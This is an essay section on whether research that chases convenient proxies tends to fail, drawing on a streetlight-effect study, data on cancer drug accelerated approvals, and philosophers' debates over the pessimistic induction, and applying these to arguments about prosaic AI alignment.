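*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024; working paper, revised June 2025) starts with a model in which everyone is rational. Several people choose, one after another, among projects of low, medium or high value. They know how common each value is, but not which projects have it. Once everyone has chosen, the values of the chosen projects become public and everyone chooses again. Each person earns the total value of their two choices. Any number of people can choose the same project without reducing its value, much as many laboratories can build on the same published finding.

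In the paper's numerical example, five people choose among five projects over two rounds. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth 0, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15, so an untested project is worth 3.6 on average. If nobody has information about the projects, each person tries a different one in the first round, and everyone moves to the best one in the second. They find a project worth 15 about two-thirds of the time, and each person earns about 14.6 on average over the two rounds.

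Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one project is worth 6. Anyone who chooses it twice earns 12 for certain. Someone who explores while the others stay put can expect 3.6 in the first round and 7.8 in the second, because they have a 20% chance of having found a 15 and can otherwise go back to the 6. That adds up to 11.4, slightly less than the explorer would earn by staying with the known project. Each of the other four would gain 1.8 on average from what the explorer learned, so exploring would benefit the group, but the explorer receives nothing for that. So all five choose the known project and earn 12 each, and nobody looks for a 15.

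Other kinds of information don't have this effect. If the known project is worth 0, people avoid it and explore the rest. If it is worth 15, they have no reason to explore. The trap also disappears when high-value projects are common enough that exploring is worthwhile for an individual, or so rare that it isn't worthwhile even for the group.

Wentworth's Carol moved to easier work because she flinched from a hard problem. The people in this model calculate correctly and still search under the streetlight, so a field of brave, clear-headed researchers could do the same.

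### The game with the gems

To test the model, Hoelzemann and colleagues ran an online game with 180 participants in December 2024. Each group of five faced five mountains, and each mountain hid a topaz (low value), a ruby (medium) or a diamond (high). In some rounds the players learned at the start what one mountain contained. The main version covered 480 rounds:

| What players knew at the start | Earnings, as a share of the maximum possible | Unknown mountains explored | Rounds in which they found a diamond, if there was one |
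|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 83% | 100% |
| Where a topaz was | 75% | 89% | 100% |
| Where a ruby was | 68% | 45% | 46% |
| Where a diamond was | 99% | 3% | 100% |

After adjusting for differences between sessions and stakes, Hoelzemann and colleagues estimated that revealing a ruby reduced group earnings by about 5% and the chance of finding a diamond by 56%. Earnings fell much less because a ruby was worth a little over half as much as a diamond. Revealing a topaz made no significant difference.

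Groups that knew about the ruby earned 4.8 euros more than groups with no information in the first period, but 8.0 euros less in the second. Anyone checking halfway through would have concluded that the information was useful.

Competition weakened the effect. When a mountain paid only the first three players to choose it in each period, revealing a ruby reduced exploration by 20 percentage points, compared with 39 in the main version. It also reduced the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 points, though this estimate is uncertain because this version had only 120 rounds. When a mountain paid only the first player to choose it, players had to spread out and the effect vanished. Science is probably closer to the main version, since the paper cites evidence that follow-on projects still receive about 79% as many citations as similar projects that came first.

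### Thousands of diseases

In 1982 researchers found a moderate link between a gene called APOA1 and Tangier disease, which leaves people with extremely low HDL cholesterol. Because of this link, researchers focused less on other candidates, and they didn't identify the real cause, the gene ABCA1, until 1999. Early studies of Gardner syndrome, an inherited disease of the colon, found only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found its cause in 1991, eight years before they found the cause of Tangier disease, although there were a similar number of publications on each disease.

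Two hand-picked examples are weak evidence, so Hoelzemann and colleagues used DisGeNET, a database that links scientific papers to the genes and diseases they study. They studied the 5,519 diseases with enough publications to suggest a genetic cause. DisGeNET scores the evidence connecting each gene to each disease, and they called a gene high-value for a disease if its score was in the top 10%, medium if it was in the next 30% and low otherwise. They recorded the highest-value gene found for each disease by 2000 and followed the search until 2019.

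By 2000, 58% of the diseases had a high-value gene, 32% had a medium one at best, and 10% had only low ones. Diseases with a medium gene were less likely ever to get a high-value one than diseases with only low ones. The paper's introduction, which cites 3,864 diseases, reports a gap of 16 percentage points and an average delay of 2.8 years. In the main analysis, which covers 4,760 diseases, the gap was 10.5 points and the delay was 1.7 years. The larger figures match a version of the analysis limited to diseases with more than 25 publications. When the researchers included every disease with more than five publications, the gap fell to about 4 points, which could be chance. It also nearly disappeared when they counted only the top 5% of scores as high-value, or ended the early period in 1995.

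The drop in exploration was more robust. In the main analysis, scientists studying diseases with an early medium gene tried about 20% fewer new genes per paper than those studying diseases with only low ones, and a clear drop appeared in every version just mentioned. Less exploration does no harm if there is nothing better to find, so Hoelzemann and colleagues looked only at diseases for which somebody had found a high-value gene by 2019. Among these, an early medium gene was associated with a delay of about nine months in finding the high-value one, which could also be chance. The evidence that a promising early result narrows the search is therefore stronger than the evidence that it delays or prevents discoveries.

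### The mouse genes

Diseases for which researchers found a medium-value gene early may differ from other diseases in ways that also make high-value genes hard to find. Hoelzemann and colleagues therefore looked for something that would make an early medium-value discovery more likely without otherwise affecting the search. They used whether a human gene has a counterpart in laboratory mice, because genes that do are cheaper to study. They estimate that these genes appeared in the scientific literature about 2.6 years earlier than other genes.

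For some diseases, many of these convenient genes happen to be of medium value, so scientists who start with them are likely to find a medium one early. Of the 27 candidate genes for Tangier disease with a mouse counterpart, seven were medium, compared with two of 23 for Gardner syndrome. The researchers used this share as what economists call an instrumental variable. They used it to predict how likely each disease was to have a medium gene as its best early find, then tested whether diseases with a higher predicted chance had worse outcomes. If the share is a matter of luck, this removes the influence of other differences between diseases.

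By this method, an early medium gene made a breakthrough 60 percentage points less likely and delayed it by about 16 years. These figures can't be compared with the 10.5 points and 1.7 years, because the comparison group now includes diseases that already had a high-value gene by 2000. The share may also not be pure luck, since a disease whose convenient genes are mostly medium may have fewer high-value genes to find. Up to a fifth of a gene's DisGeNET score comes from experiments on mice and rats, so a mouse counterpart can affect a gene's measured value as well as its convenience. For these reasons, the mouse genes are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

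Hoelzemann and colleagues also report that the effect is weaker where more scientists compete, but the gene data are weaker evidence about competition than the game is. For diseases in the bottom quarter by number of lead researchers, an early medium gene made a breakthrough about 17 percentage points less likely. In the top quarter the estimated drop was only 4 points, but that estimate is so uncertain that the true drop could be large. The estimated delays were almost the same, at 2.5 years in the bottom quarter and 2.3 in the top.

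A critic of prosaic alignment can use this study, but would need to show more than that researchers started somewhere convenient. The critic would also need to show that their early results are good enough to keep people there and that something better is within reach. Plainly bad early results do little harm, because people leave. The study also isn't evidence that convenient research usually fails. By 2019 scientists had found a high-value gene for 72% of the 5,519 diseases, despite their preference for genes that were easy to study. That figure measures success only roughly, because the scores are relative and rise somewhat with the number of papers about a gene.

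### Cancer drugs approved on a proxy

Since 1992, the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease based on its effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumor size, that the agency considers reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. Depending on the result, this "accelerated approval" may be converted into a regular one or withdrawn. Each approval covers a single use of a drug, such as treating one type of cancer, and the FDA publishes a full list of these approvals.

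Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, followed all 166 accelerated approvals for cancer from 1992 through 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 of them to full approval, 30 had been withdrawn and 34 were still pending. If conversion counts as success, the proxies did well, succeeding in 77% of the decided cases.

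Conversion to regular approval is a lenient test, however, because the confirmatory trial may also rely on a proxy. Only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials showed that patients lived longer. The American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* describes 48 conversions, seven of which were based on tumor response, the same kind of evidence that usually supports accelerated approval.

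Stricter tests give lower success rates. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) examined 90 approvals from 2012 to 2020. By November 2024, trials had shown longer survival for 27 and no survival benefit for 30. The effect on survival was still unknown for the other 33, often because the trials had no comparison group or hadn't run long enough.

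*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, published in 2024, also counts better quality of life as a success. It covers 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017, all with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 29 of them to regular approval. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, 14 of the 29 extended life, six improved only quality of life, and nine did neither.

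| What counts as success | Years of approval | Number of approvals | Succeeded | Failed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The FDA converted the approval | 1992–2022 | 166 | 61% | 18% | 20% |
| Patients lived longer | 2012–2020 | 90 | 30% | 33% | 37% |
| Patients lived longer or better | 2013–2017 | 46 | 43% | 41% | 15% |

If only longer survival counts as success, the failure rate could be anywhere from 33% to 70%, depending on the undecided cases. Most of these are probably failures, because drugs that extend life tend to be converted to regular approval sooner. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues found that the median time to conversion was 2.2 years for those drugs and 3.7 years for the rest. *Assessing outcomes emerging after conversion to regular approval for cancer drug indications* (Tibau, Romano and colleagues, 2025) followed 77 converted approvals for a median of five more years.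 Of the 52 that had relied on proxies at conversion, only seven later showed a survival benefit. If the 33 undecided cases in the study by Naci and colleagues succeeded at the same rate, four or five would succeed, and the overall failure rate would be about 65%.

An even larger share of the newest cohort is undecided. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* (Du, Zhang and Yang, 2026) covers 161 conditional US cancer approvals based on trials in which everyone took the drug. By August 2025, the FDA had converted 71 to full approval, 23 had been withdrawn, and 67 were still awaiting a decision.

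### What a failed trial means

A finding of "no survival benefit" usually means that the trial did not detect one. Trials often have too few deaths to reveal a modest improvement, even when the proxy is sound. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* (2026) shows this with simulated trials of cancer screening, where the proxy was the number of cancers found at an advanced stage. The trials had a 76% chance of detecting an effect on the proxy but only a 37% chance of detecting one on cancer deaths, so in some trials a valid proxy appeared to have failed.

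Pooling trials reduces this problem. *Efficacy and Safety Evidence Supporting Cancer Drug Approvals in Switzerland (2001–2020)* combines 194 randomized trials of drugs that the Swiss authorities approved. On average, the drugs reduced the risk of the cancer growing or returning (the proxy) by 45% and the risk of death (the target) by 24%. Approved drugs probably did better than most, but their effect on the proxy generally carried over to the target in a weaker form. Counting individual trials can therefore make the proxies look worse than they are.

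Counting also treats all successes as equal, so a funder who judged this policy by its success rate alone would miss most of what it achieved. Naci and colleagues studied patients on Medicare, the US government's health insurance program for people aged 65 and over. They estimated that getting the drugs before the confirmatory trials were over added about 76,000 years of life between 2012 and 2022. Three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of that gain, and only ten added half a year or more per patient.

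This estimate also compares acting on a proxy with waiting for better evidence, a comparison missing from lists of streetlight failures. Acting early saved more years of life than it lost, even though most of the approvals had no proven survival benefit. It cost about $263,000 for each year of life gained, which is above the common US thresholds for good value of $100,000 to $150,000. Whether the policy was worthwhile depends on what else the money could have bought.

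### How well the proxies track survival

Researchers can also test a proxy by checking, across many trials of similar treatments, whether the drugs with the largest effects on the proxy also had the largest effects on survival. They often report the result as R², the share of the variation in survival effects that effects on the proxy account for. R² ranges from 0 for a useless proxy to 1 for a perfect one.

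A European Journal of Cancer review of such comparisons found that most proxies in cancer research had a "low or modest correlation" with survival, as quoted in Links Medicus' *Association Between Surrogate End-points and Overall Survival in Oncology* (2019). According to *Uncertain magnitude of benefit of early second-generation androgen receptor antagonist treatment* (2026), Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments considers a proxy highly reliable only if R² is at least 0.72 even at the low end of the margin of error. It considers a proxy invalid if R² is no more than 0.49 even at the high end.

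An average failure rate hides large differences between proxies, even when it covers only one disease. *A framework to evaluate surrogate endpoints at the trial level* reviews 39 evaluations of 12 proxies in colorectal cancer. The time patients live without the cancer returning was an excellent proxy for survival, with a median R² of 0.92. For cancer that had already spread, tumor shrinkage and the time before the cancer grew again were weak proxies.

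Drug developers have been moving toward weaker proxies. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports on a study of 385 US approvals of cancer drugs for adults. Survival was the main measure in 40% of approvals from 2006 to 2010, but only 18.7% from 2021 to 2025. Over the same period, the share based on tumor response rose from 10% to 42.6%, although tumor response tracks survival less closely than the time before a cancer grows does. This is strong evidence for the critics' claim that a field can drift toward what is easy to measure even when everyone knows the target.

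People who rely on proxies don't always show that they have checked them. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* (2025) examines selected appraisals by NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to pay for. The appraisals used 37 proxies but reported the strength of association with the final outcome for only six.

### What the approval list leaves out

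The lists of accelerated approvals include nearly every drug approved this way, but they omit drugs that never improved the proxy enough to be approved. This omission doesn't affect estimates of how often success on a proxy leads to success on the target, but it makes estimates of how often a research program that starts with a proxy succeeds much too high.

Some of the missing drugs might have worked. The heart drug timolol saved lives with little effect on heart rhythm, and a cancer drug that extended life without shrinking tumors could easily be missing from these lists. Nobody can count such drugs from approvals alone, because companies usually stop testing a drug that fails on the proxy.

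Drugs that went straight to regular approval are missing too. Some had already been shown to extend life, so leaving them out makes cancer research look less successful. But Al-Faruque reports that most recent approvals based on proxies were regular ones, which lack the confirmatory trials that accelerated approval requires, so any failures of those proxies may go unnoticed for much longer.

### Compared with the famous cases

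Proxies failed less often and less severely in the cancer data than the body counts and the heart drugs alone might lead someone to expect. About a third of approvals have a proven survival benefit, about a third have been tested without showing one, and the rest are undecided. Naci and colleagues estimated that four of the 90 approvals shortened patients' lives on average, whereas the heart drugs more than doubled the death rate in their trial. A more typical failure is an expensive drug that shrinks tumors and has side effects but doesn't measurably extend life, and such drugs rarely become cautionary tales.

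A writer who cited cases selectively could easily make this mixed record look like a list of failures, but the proxies don't look safe even when every case is counted. These drugs did well on a measure that the FDA considered reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and most of them still have no proven effect on survival.

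## What did philosophers learn from arguing over a list of failed theories?

Researchers can count every cancer drug that received accelerated approval because the FDA lists them all. Nobody has a complete list of scientific theories, but philosophers have argued for more than forty years about what an incomplete list can show. Their dispute closely resembles the one about streetlight failures, and it has exposed several mistakes that critics or defenders of prosaic alignment could also make.

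### Laudan's list

Scientific realists think the best current theories are at least roughly true, even about things nobody can see, such as electrons. Their main argument, the no-miracles argument, is that it would take a miracle for a false theory to make so many accurate predictions. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, answered with a list of about a dozen once-successful theories that scientists now reject, including the theories of phlogiston, a substance chemists thought burning objects gave off, and caloric, a fluid physicists thought carried heat.

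Laudan said he could extend the list "ad nauseam". He also guessed that for every successful past theory about things that really exist, one could find half a dozen successful theories about things that don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* asks where this ratio came from and how to decide what counts as one theory. Laudan had not counted the successful theories that scientists still accept.

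Other philosophers went further and argued that if most successful theories of the past were false, today's probably are too. This argument, called the pessimistic induction, has nearly the same form as the argument from streetlight failures. In both, the conclusion about a current case rests on what happened in remembered ones.

### Replacing the list with a sample

Moti Mizrahi objected that Laudan had cherry-picked his cases. In 2013 he collected 124 instances of the word "theory", mostly from reference works, and picked 40 at random. Scientists still accepted 29 of these, had abandoned six and were debating five. He concluded that the evidence supports optimism better than pessimism.

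The philosopher Brad Wray called this work preliminary, so Mizrahi tried again in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*. He searched a dictionary of chemistry, a dictionary of physics and a companion to the history of science for the terms "theory", "entity" and "posit". He found 1,046 entries and again drew 40 at random. He classed 32 as accepted, three as abandoned (the ether, absolute space and epigenesis) and five as debated.

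Drawing at random kept Mizrahi's preferences out of the selection, but it couldn't correct for any bias in which theories the books covered. Mizrahi points out that his dictionaries include discarded ideas such as caloric, but they may cover them less fully, since people consult a chemistry dictionary mainly to understand current chemistry. Ruhmkorff made this criticism of the 2013 sample in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, noting that three of its four sources were not mainly historical.

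Some of the 40 entries also overlap. The accepted ones include "ion", "ion pair", "ion atmosphere", "radical ion" and "counterions", so one successful idea counts five times. The classification is uncertain too. Mizrahi lists the multiverse as debated in this sample but as a current posit in another, which he drew from physics journals. He compares the 42 current posits in that physics sample with the 12 abandoned ones on Laudan's list, but this shows very little, because recent papers mostly contain posits that scientists currently take seriously, and Laudan could have made his list longer.

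A random sample can only be as fair as its sampling frame, the list a researcher draws it from. Even a random sample of research programs from textbooks would contain mostly successes, because textbooks teach methods that worked.

Ludwig Fahrbach objected instead that Laudan's cases are too old. The number of scientific papers has doubled every 15 to 20 years, and he estimates that scientists abandoned all of Laudan's theories during the first 5% of all scientific work. He says almost all of the most successful theories of the past 50 to 80 years have survived. Wray replied that someone could have said the same in 1950 about theories accepted since 1890, or in 1890 about theories accepted since 1830, and would have been wrong both times. One objection in the encyclopedia is that Wray treats scientists of every period as equally far from the truth, when later ones may have had better evidence.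 But Wray is right that recent theories have had less time to fail. The same is true of recent research programs, so a count that includes many of them and treats "not yet abandoned" as success will look too favorable.

### One seat with many occupants

Marc Lange found a problem that would affect even a complete list of failed theories, which he calls the turnover fallacy. Saatsi (2005), in *On the Pessimistic Induction and Two Fallacies*, explains it with a company that has a ten-member board. A new director learns that the board's membership has changed 240 times in ten years, and infers that most of the board will probably be gone within a year. But nine directors may have served for the whole ten years while one seat changed hands 240 times.

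Suppose ten scientific fields each accept one theory at a time. Nine of them find a true theory in 1900 and keep it for a century. The tenth replaces its theory every four years and accepts 25 over the century, all of them false. A historian who lists every accepted theory will count 34, of which 25 (74%) are false. Yet in any given year, nine of the ten accepted theories are true. Lange argues that to show that today's theories are probably false, a pessimist would need to show that most of the theories accepted at most past moments were false. That is harder to believe than the claim that most theories ever accepted were false.

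One hard problem can fill a list of research failures in the same way. Each disappointing trial of a drug targeting amyloid added a failure, whereas a disease that responded to the first drug tried would add only one success. Whether to count attempts or problems depends on the question. A funder considering one more attempt needs the failure rate per attempt, while someone asking whether fields that begin with proxies eventually reach their targets needs the rate per field. Lange's point isn't entirely reassuring for alignment researchers, because alignment could be like the tenth field. The new director in the story has also just replaced somebody, so the director's job may be the one with frequent turnover.

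Saatsi thinks Lange is right about many inductions but wrong about Laudan, who was not predicting which theories scientists would replace. On Saatsi's reading, Laudan assumed what the realists believe and derived a contradiction from it:

1. Assume that a theory's success is a reliable sign that it is true.
2. Then most of today's successful theories are true.
3. Then most past theories are false, because they conflict with today's.
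4. But many of those past theories were successful.
5. So success is not a reliable sign of truth.

This conclusion doesn't depend on how fast theories change. Saatsi says it would hold even if all of today's theories were likely to be true, because Laudan was attacking the realists' reason for believing them.

A critic of prosaic alignment could similarly argue that good results on safety tests are not a reason to expect safe AI, because researchers elsewhere had good results on proxies and still missed their targets. By not predicting that the research will fail, the critic avoids Lange's objection. But the argument still depends on the step from 4 to 5, where Saatsi's opponents think it fails.

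### The missing base rate

Peter Lewis objected that many successful theories can be false even if success is a good test of truth. Colin Howson had found a similar error in the no-miracles argument. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, combined the two criticisms to explain why neither side can win in the debate over scientific realism.

They describe a disease that one person in 1,000 has. A test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. About 51 people in 1,000 will test positive and only one of them will be ill, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of having the disease. Many people, including physicians, guess a much higher figure because they ignore how rare the disease is.

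Success could be a similar test of truth. Suppose that every true theory succeeds and so do 5% of false ones. If only 10 of 1,210 past theories were true, then 60 false theories and 10 true ones succeeded, which is Laudan's ratio of six to one. Now suppose that half of today's theories are true and that success is as good a test as before. About 95% of today's successful theories are then true. Laudan's ratio is therefore compatible with either high or low confidence in current science.

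Proxies work the same way. If few of the drugs in development extend life, most of those that do well on even a good proxy may fail to do so. A high failure rate may then reflect how rare effective drugs are, and the proxy may be better than it looks. Likewise, if very few safety methods would work on highly capable AI, most methods that pass a good test will still fail, as the critics expect. But researchers who start with the hard part would also be looking for something rare, so the failures wouldn't show that starting there is the better approach.

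Magnus and Callender add that a test with many false positives can still be useful. Quarantining everyone who tested positive would inconvenience 50 healthy people, compared with 999 if doctors quarantined everyone. Doctors could also save money by giving a better, more expensive test only to the 51 people who tested positive. Researchers can similarly use a weak proxy to choose which ideas deserve a more demanding test. But philosophers have no further test that shows whether a successful theory is true, and alignment researchers may also lack the most important further test, for the reason Bowkis and colleagues give.

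Realists and their critics therefore both need to know what share of theories are true, and Magnus and Callender think neither can find out. Anyone who knew the share wouldn't need either argument, and assuming a share means assuming the answer. Magnus and Callender don't think random sampling from history would help, because it would be like pouring half the balls from one urn into another and drawing only from the second. The draws would be a good guide to the first urn only if both had the same mix of balls, and realists and their critics disagree about whether past and present theories have the same mix of true and false ones. Stathis Psillos later defended the no-miracles argument with cases in which people can properly ignore base rates, but *On No Miracles and the Base Rate Fallacy* examines those cases and finds the defense inadequate.

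Saatsi doubts that the share has a clear meaning. Calculating it requires counting theories that were both false and unsuccessful, and he asks whether these should include only proposals by eminent scientists, everything in the journals, or something else. The answer could change the result enormously. Someone calculating a failure rate for research programs would likewise have to decide whether to count projects that a student dropped after one summer.

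Magnus and Callender recommend replacing "wholesale" arguments, which cover all or most of science, with "retail" arguments about particular things. Scientists came to accept atoms in the early twentieth century because of specific theories and experiments, and nobody argued that most theories involving atoms had turned out to be true. A retail argument can still use base rates if there is an independent way to estimate them. For example, physicists looking for the W particle had to know how often other events would look like it, and they could work this out from theories they had already tested.

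Magnus and Callender acknowledge that there is no sharp line between wholesale and retail arguments. The study of accelerated approvals falls somewhere in between, because it covers many drugs, but researchers know how many there are and can check survival separately. The claim that "research that starts with proxies usually fails" is at the wholesale end. Whether passing a particular deception test makes a model less likely to deceive people in use is a retail question.

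### A sample or a set of counterexamples

People can use the same list as a sample, to estimate how common something is, or as a set of counterexamples, to show that a general claim has exceptions. A sample has to be representative, but it doesn't matter how anyone found the counterexamples.

In 2013 Peter Vickers published a new list of 20 cases in which a theory that scientists later rejected had apparently led to a correct prediction. For example, Niels Bohr correctly predicted the colors of light that ionized helium gives off, using a model of the atom that physicists have since replaced. Vickers wrote that the cases leave the realist "having to say something". Mizrahi, in *Historical Inductions*, replies that the list is too small and too carefully chosen to be a sample. Mizrahi argues that it doesn't work as a set of counterexamples either, because realists claim only that success makes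 truth probable, and a few exceptions don't refute that claim, just as a few smokers who never get lung cancer don't refute the claim that smoking raises the risk.

Mizrahi is right about the logic, but the comparison with smoking makes the realists' position look stronger than it is. Healthy smokers don't disprove the link between smoking and cancer because researchers have followed very large numbers of other smokers. Nobody has comparable data on theories, so nobody can say whether Vickers's cases are unusual.

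The encyclopedia describes a dilemma for the pessimists. Their argument is weak if it is an induction from a sample. If it is instead a deduction from counterexamples, one case is enough, and that case could be current rather than past, so the history of science becomes irrelevant.

Critics who cite streetlight failures face the same choice. The heart drugs are enough to refute the claim that improving a proxy always improves the target, so Vietnam and ten more cases add nothing to the refutation. But even a hundred hand-picked failures wouldn't show that proxies usually fail. Leo Gao's defense of prosaic alignment doesn't depend on proxies always working, since he thinks most papers in a successful field lead nowhere.

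Some of Laudan's counterexamples were unsuccessful theories about things that do exist. Lu's *Handout of Laudan's "A Confutation of Convergent Realism"* cites his example of early atomic theories in chemistry, which were unsuccessful even though atoms exist. A hard-part-first program with few results could likewise be on the right track. Slow progress therefore doesn't prove such a program mistaken, but the example doesn't show that slow programs are usually right.

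Counterexamples can also force people to make a claim more precise. Many realists answered Laudan by separating the parts of a theory that produced its successes from the parts that didn't contribute to them. Fresnel, for example, thought light was a wave in the ether. Physicists gave up the ether but kept his equations for how much light a surface reflects. These realists now claim only that the parts that produced a theory's successes are probably true.

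The philosopher Kyle Stanford suspects realists of hindsight. He argues that they use current theories to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts made it work, so the two are almost bound to match. Psillos answers that scientists can often identify the parts that make a theory work without knowing what will replace it. For example, astronomers knew how much of the slow shift in Mercury's orbit Newton's law of gravity explained, and how much it didn't, before Einstein explained the rest.

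When defenders of tractable-first research credit Jelinek's group with next-word prediction, a task that outlasted the group's trigram models, they should take seriously Stanford's suspicion that people pick out the valuable part of past work by looking at what survived. Alignment researchers can avoid this problem by writing down in advance which part of a project they expect to still be useful when AI is much more capable.

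### Smaller classes

Ruhmkorff thinks pessimists should stop arguing about science as a whole and look at one field or one method at a time. His example is a 2005 study by John Ioannidis of 45 medical findings, each published in a leading journal and cited more than 1,000 times. Researchers had retested 34 of them. Later and more powerful studies contradicted seven and found an effect less than half as large in seven more, so 14 of the 34 (41%) did not hold up. One of these was a 1991 report that hormone therapy greatly reduces women's risk of heart disease. Later trials found that it increased the risk.

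Ioannidis chose these studies by how often other researchers had cited them, regardless of how they turned out. He compared them with less-cited papers from the same journals and years, 33% of which did not hold up. With so few studies, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The narrow scope solves several problems with Laudan's list. Each published finding is one case, so nobody has to decide where one theory ends and another begins. Methods changed little between 1990 and 2003, the period Ioannidis covered, so an older finding is a reasonable guide to a newer one. Ioannidis could also look for causes of failure. Later research contradicted five of the six findings that came from studies without random assignment, and the findings that held up came from larger studies (a median of 2,165 people, against 624). A reader can check whether a new study has the same weaknesses, which is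 much more useful than knowing that 41% of a group of studies were wrong. Candidate-gene studies also had small samples and did even worse.

A narrow class still needs a sensible definition of failure. Ruhmkorff notes that under Ioannidis's rules, if one study finds that a drug lowers cholesterol by 10% and a later one finds 65%, the first result counts as confirmed, but if the 65% result comes first, it counts as exaggerated.

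The conclusion is also narrow. Ruhmkorff applies it to early findings on a medical question, before larger studies have appeared, and says it casts no doubt on the germ theory of disease. Applying the 41% to AI safety tests would be just as wrong. Someone could instead collect every published safety test of a certain type and check how often the results held up on later models.

Ruhmkorff adds that past failures within a field can be encouraging. If the first five suspects in a murder have alibis, a detective has more reason to suspect the sixth. But the detective may also wonder whether the murderer is on the list. Ruhmkorff gives an example with 100 candidate theories and a 10% initial chance that the true one isn't among them. After 50 have failed, that chance has risen to only 18%, but it reaches 53% after 90 failures and 92% after 99.

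If alignment researchers tried one proxy after another and each failed, they would have fewer left to try and more reason to suspect that no available proxy tracks the target. How quickly their suspicion should grow depends on how likely they thought this was at the start, and much of their disagreement with critics is about that starting probability. Failures in other fields, such as the use of body counts in Vietnam, don't eliminate methods of testing an AI model in this way.

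### Theories are true or false, but programs can be partly useful

Newton's mechanics is on one of the newer lists of successful but false theories, because relativity and quantum mechanics have replaced it as an account of how the world works. Engineers still use it every day, and it would be one of the greatest successes on a list of research programs. Philosophers ask whether a theory is true or close to true, but people who fund research want to know how useful a program was. Sorting programs into successes and failures therefore loses more of what matters than sorting theories into true and false.

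Research programs also compete differently from theories. Evidence for one theory of heat counts against a conflicting one because they can't both be true, but two research programs with the same goal can both succeed, or one can supply tools that the other needs.

Research programs are easier to judge than theories in one respect. Philosophers have to use current theories to decide which old ones were false, so a pessimist has to rely on theories that the pessimistic induction calls into doubt. People can check whether patients lived longer or a machine transcribed speech correctly without settling a dispute about truth. Magnus and Callender thought nobody could know the base rate for theories, but researchers can partly estimate it for research programs, at least for those that are old enough to have a result and whose targets someone eventually measured.

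## How would a fair reference class of proxy-driven research be built?

Planners can estimate how a large project will turn out by starting from the results of similar past projects instead of from the plan. This works best when the past projects are numerous and much alike. Research programs are much more varied, so estimating a failure rate for those that pursued convenient proxies requires strict criteria for which cases to include.

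### Reference class forecasting

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman came across the idea of a reference class in the 1970s, when he and some colleagues in Israel were writing a school course on decision-making. Everyone on the team guessed that the work would take between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% of them had never finished and that none of the others had taken less than seven years. He had not used this record when he made his own optimistic guess just before, and the team ended up taking eight years.

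In 1993 Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called a forecast based on the details of a plan the "inside view" and a forecast based on similar cases the "outside view". The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg later developed the outside view into reference class forecasting, a method for construction projects. A planner picks a class of completed projects, checks how far they went over budget, and raises the new project's cost estimate until the remaining risk of an overrun is acceptable.

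An early official use of reference class forecasting was for a tram line in Edinburgh in 2004. Its promoters had estimated £255 million and added a 25% contingency, for a total of about £320 million. In Flyvbjerg's class of rail projects, one in five had gone more than 57% over budget, so a budget with an 80% chance of being enough came to about £400 million. In 2014 Edinburgh opened a single line, built from parts of two planned routes, for £776 million. The figures aren't directly comparable, but even the reference class estimate seems to have been too optimistic.

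Rail projects have an initial budget and a final cost. Many research programs have no such clear record, and it is much harder to say which of them are alike.

### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many classes, and these can have very different base rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A company planning a trial in early colorectal cancer could look at proxies across all cancer research, where most are weak, or only at proxies for its own disease, where one is excellent.

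The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. That often helps, but two narrow classes can overlap without either containing the other. The company's trial might belong both to "trials in colorectal cancer" and to "trials of drugs that act on the immune system", with no data on trials that are both. If the company keeps adding details, it ends up with a class that contains only its own trial, which has no results yet.

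Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem extends beyond the definition of probability as a frequency, and that the other main accounts either face a version of it or avoid it by giving no guidance about what to expect. He concluded that probabilities are fundamentally relative to a condition, such as membership of a class. If he is right, "the failure rate of research like this" has no single correct value. A forecaster can only give the rate for a stated class and show how much it changes when the class does.

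### A procedure

Researchers should write down their rules, and preferably publish them, before they look up how any program ended.

1. Define the unit as one program with one stated target. The target should come from something people wrote at the time, such as a grant application. Otherwise a critic can count each failed amyloid drug as a separate failure, and a defender can divide speech recognition into a dozen successes.

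2. Admit programs by features that people could see at the start. "The proxy was quicker or cheaper to measure than the target" is a usable rule. "The researchers mistook what was measurable for what was important" is not, because people usually decide this after a failure. Using it would be selection on the outcome.

3. Take the cases from a dated list that somebody made for another purpose. The US National Institutes of Health has a public database of the grants it has funded since the 1980s, and trial registers list many trials before they have results. Such lists include dull failures and forgotten successes, so they reduce survivorship bias. They still omit ideas that nobody funded, and a random draw can't correct this, as Mizrahi's sample of theories from reference books showed.

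4. Fix the deadline and the meaning of success. This stops people from choosing the verdict they like after seeing the results. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials on heart disease that one US institute had funded. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers began registering their main outcomes in advance around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin suspect that earlier teams had more freedom to pick a flattering one.

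5. Have coders judge the early record without knowing the result. Somebody else should prepare a file on each program, containing only documents from before the outcome and with the names removed. The coders then estimate the program's chance of success. Telling them to ignore a known ending would not be enough, since Fischhoff's students could barely do it. Coders will recognize some programs anyway, and should say which, so that the researchers can check whether those scores differ.

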